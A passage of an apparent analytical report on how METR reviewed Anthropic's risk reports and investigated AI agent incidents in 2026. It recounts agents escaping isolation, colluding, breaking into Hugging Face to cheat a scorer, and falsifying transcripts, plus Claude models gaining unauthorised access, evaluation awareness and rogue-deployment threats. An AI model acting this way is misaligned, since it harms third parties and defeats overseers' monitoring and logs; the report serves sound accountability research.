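Suppose a developer's pipeline passes a model, and outside human reviewers then read 5,000 new runs and find ten unsafe ones. The unsafe rate is 0.2%, well under the 1% limit, so the decision to release was right. But the pipeline's judge might still miss three quarters of unsafe runs, and the next model it passes might be over the limit.

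METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was safe, and its developer could fairly cite this in defence of that release. But it doesn't justify using the same procedure again, particularly as some of METR's evidence appeared only after the release and could not have informed the decision.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next *Risk Report*, from August 2026, covered models up to July 15. It now listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated R&D "low", after arguing in its February report that this risk was very low. It was less sure of the new assessment because the best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

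The report also disclosed a fault that the February report had missed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, about 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations there. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, so none of this traffic reached the monitoring systems. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen the raw transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as suspicious. Of these, 62 were read closely, and Anthropic found no clear malicious use. METR's reviews of the February material covered sabotage and automated R&D, so even a perfect review of those subjects could have missed this problem.

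As with the system card described earlier, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review how candid the August report was. The model described the report as mostly candid but listed three problems: one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

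METR reviewed two sections of the August report. The first review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

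For the second, METR saw far more, including extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D by then.

The private report also contained a more uncertain estimate than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Privately, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two"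 would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty readers would need to interpret it.

METR published a broader study of the same question on the same day. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Individual productivity and benchmark growth are different quantities, but the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows why a survey alone is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

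METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's description of what is missing. In a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could also help other developers speed up.

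Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers received company laptops and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its right to block their publications and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may describe the removals and say whether it considers them justified.

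### Four companies in one assessment

A review of one company's report cannot show whether other developers have the same problems. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the reasoning those models write before acting, and private information about how the company used and monitored them.

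METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months. According to The Decoder, the evidence includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, such as by escaping test environments or trying to cover their tracks.

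The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing its results.

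METR disclosed that it needs good relationships with the companies and that this affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Letting companies withdraw silently may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part at all, but it limits what the report can establish about the industry.

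### Investigating agents that broke into other systems

People investigating an incident start from a known failure, so they can ask what earlier checks missed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. These covered the models and instructions involved, what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI could redact private information from the findings, but the investigators could describe the terms of the agreement.

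METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were working on a hacking benchmark in which many of the tasks were impossible. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

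The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Some learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such a substitution. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, and the steps used to set up the trick remained visible. Even so, this weakens the assumption that logs kept by the provider will reveal any tampering by the agent, because the agents changed the information before it was logged.

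The investigators also checked whether they had the relevant records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 selected transcripts. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then picked 100 messages at random from the message board, searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts still lacked small parts, but this check was better evidence of completeness than OpenAI's word alone.

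There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote over a thousand pages and made errors that took some time to catch. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and in one case it did not say explicitly that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

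About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of Sol, which the investigators also used to analyze the attack. They could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of it lying. They spot-checked its work where they could and said that investigating without AI would have been completely infeasible in the same time. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the subtler conclusions about what the agents intended.

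OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune (2026). The account covered events before and after the period the investigators could examine. The investigators did not see it beforehand, and their agreement did not include confirming it. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says that the investigators' work informed its analysis and that it also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings.

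Preparing for an outside investigation can help a developer find incidents before the investigation begins, as it did at Anthropic. In July, after an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

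The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the subject of METR's first two reviews that year. METR had said it was more confident in its conclusion because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. The January case happened in testing, so it does not contradict that statement, but it shows that the absence of known incidents can be weak evidence when nobody has searched all the records.

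Anthropic also corrected its diagnosis. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed, and it now found biased reasoning and recklessness. For example, Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited its transcript to make this clearer, the model still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous.

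Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four cases and lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR gets transcripts from outside the incident periods, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than those at OpenAI, where the investigators could not directly search the company's infrastructure or query the model responsible for most of the attack. METR's November studies of Anthropic are separate from this investigation.

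### Recomputed, re-judged or taken on trust

METR's published work contains findings with very different kinds of support. In some cases reviewers redid a calculation or count, in others they formed their own view of the evidence, and in others they accepted what the company told them:

| Subject | Recomputed | Re-judged | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Little; METR compared the "0 of 16" with the fuller survey results | The reasoning behind 15 claims | The 4% scan failure, the staff review that followed, and the flaws in the side-task experiment |
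| February section on automated R&D | The survey tally, which had one missing answer counted as negative | Whether the survey supported "very low" | That staff answers were recorded correctly |
| August section on automated R&D | The acceleration of 1.97 | Whether the models had crossed the early-warning threshold | That the internal figures were accurate |
| OpenAI incident | Counts of messages and agents, and the coverage of the transcripts | The agents' reasoning and deception, mostly by GPT-5.6 Sol | That OpenAI had not redacted the transcripts, and that the scorer did not read them |

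METR's own tests of the models produced new evidence instead of checking the company's, so they do not fit any of these columns. These tests were among the main reasons METR could accept a conclusion even though it found the published support for it inadequate.

For the Opus 4.6 report, METR reassessed the argument but apparently not the test results. Its list of the private material it received includes no transcripts from Anthropic's alignment tests. With the same access, a reviewer of the invented developer could have learned which judge graded the 1,000 runs and how many had crashed, but could not have found the nine unsafe runs the judge missed.

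Whether someone can recompute a figure also depends on what data they can see. METR could calculate the 1.97 because it had the private figures, but readers with only the redacted version have to trust both Anthropic's data and METR's arithmetic.
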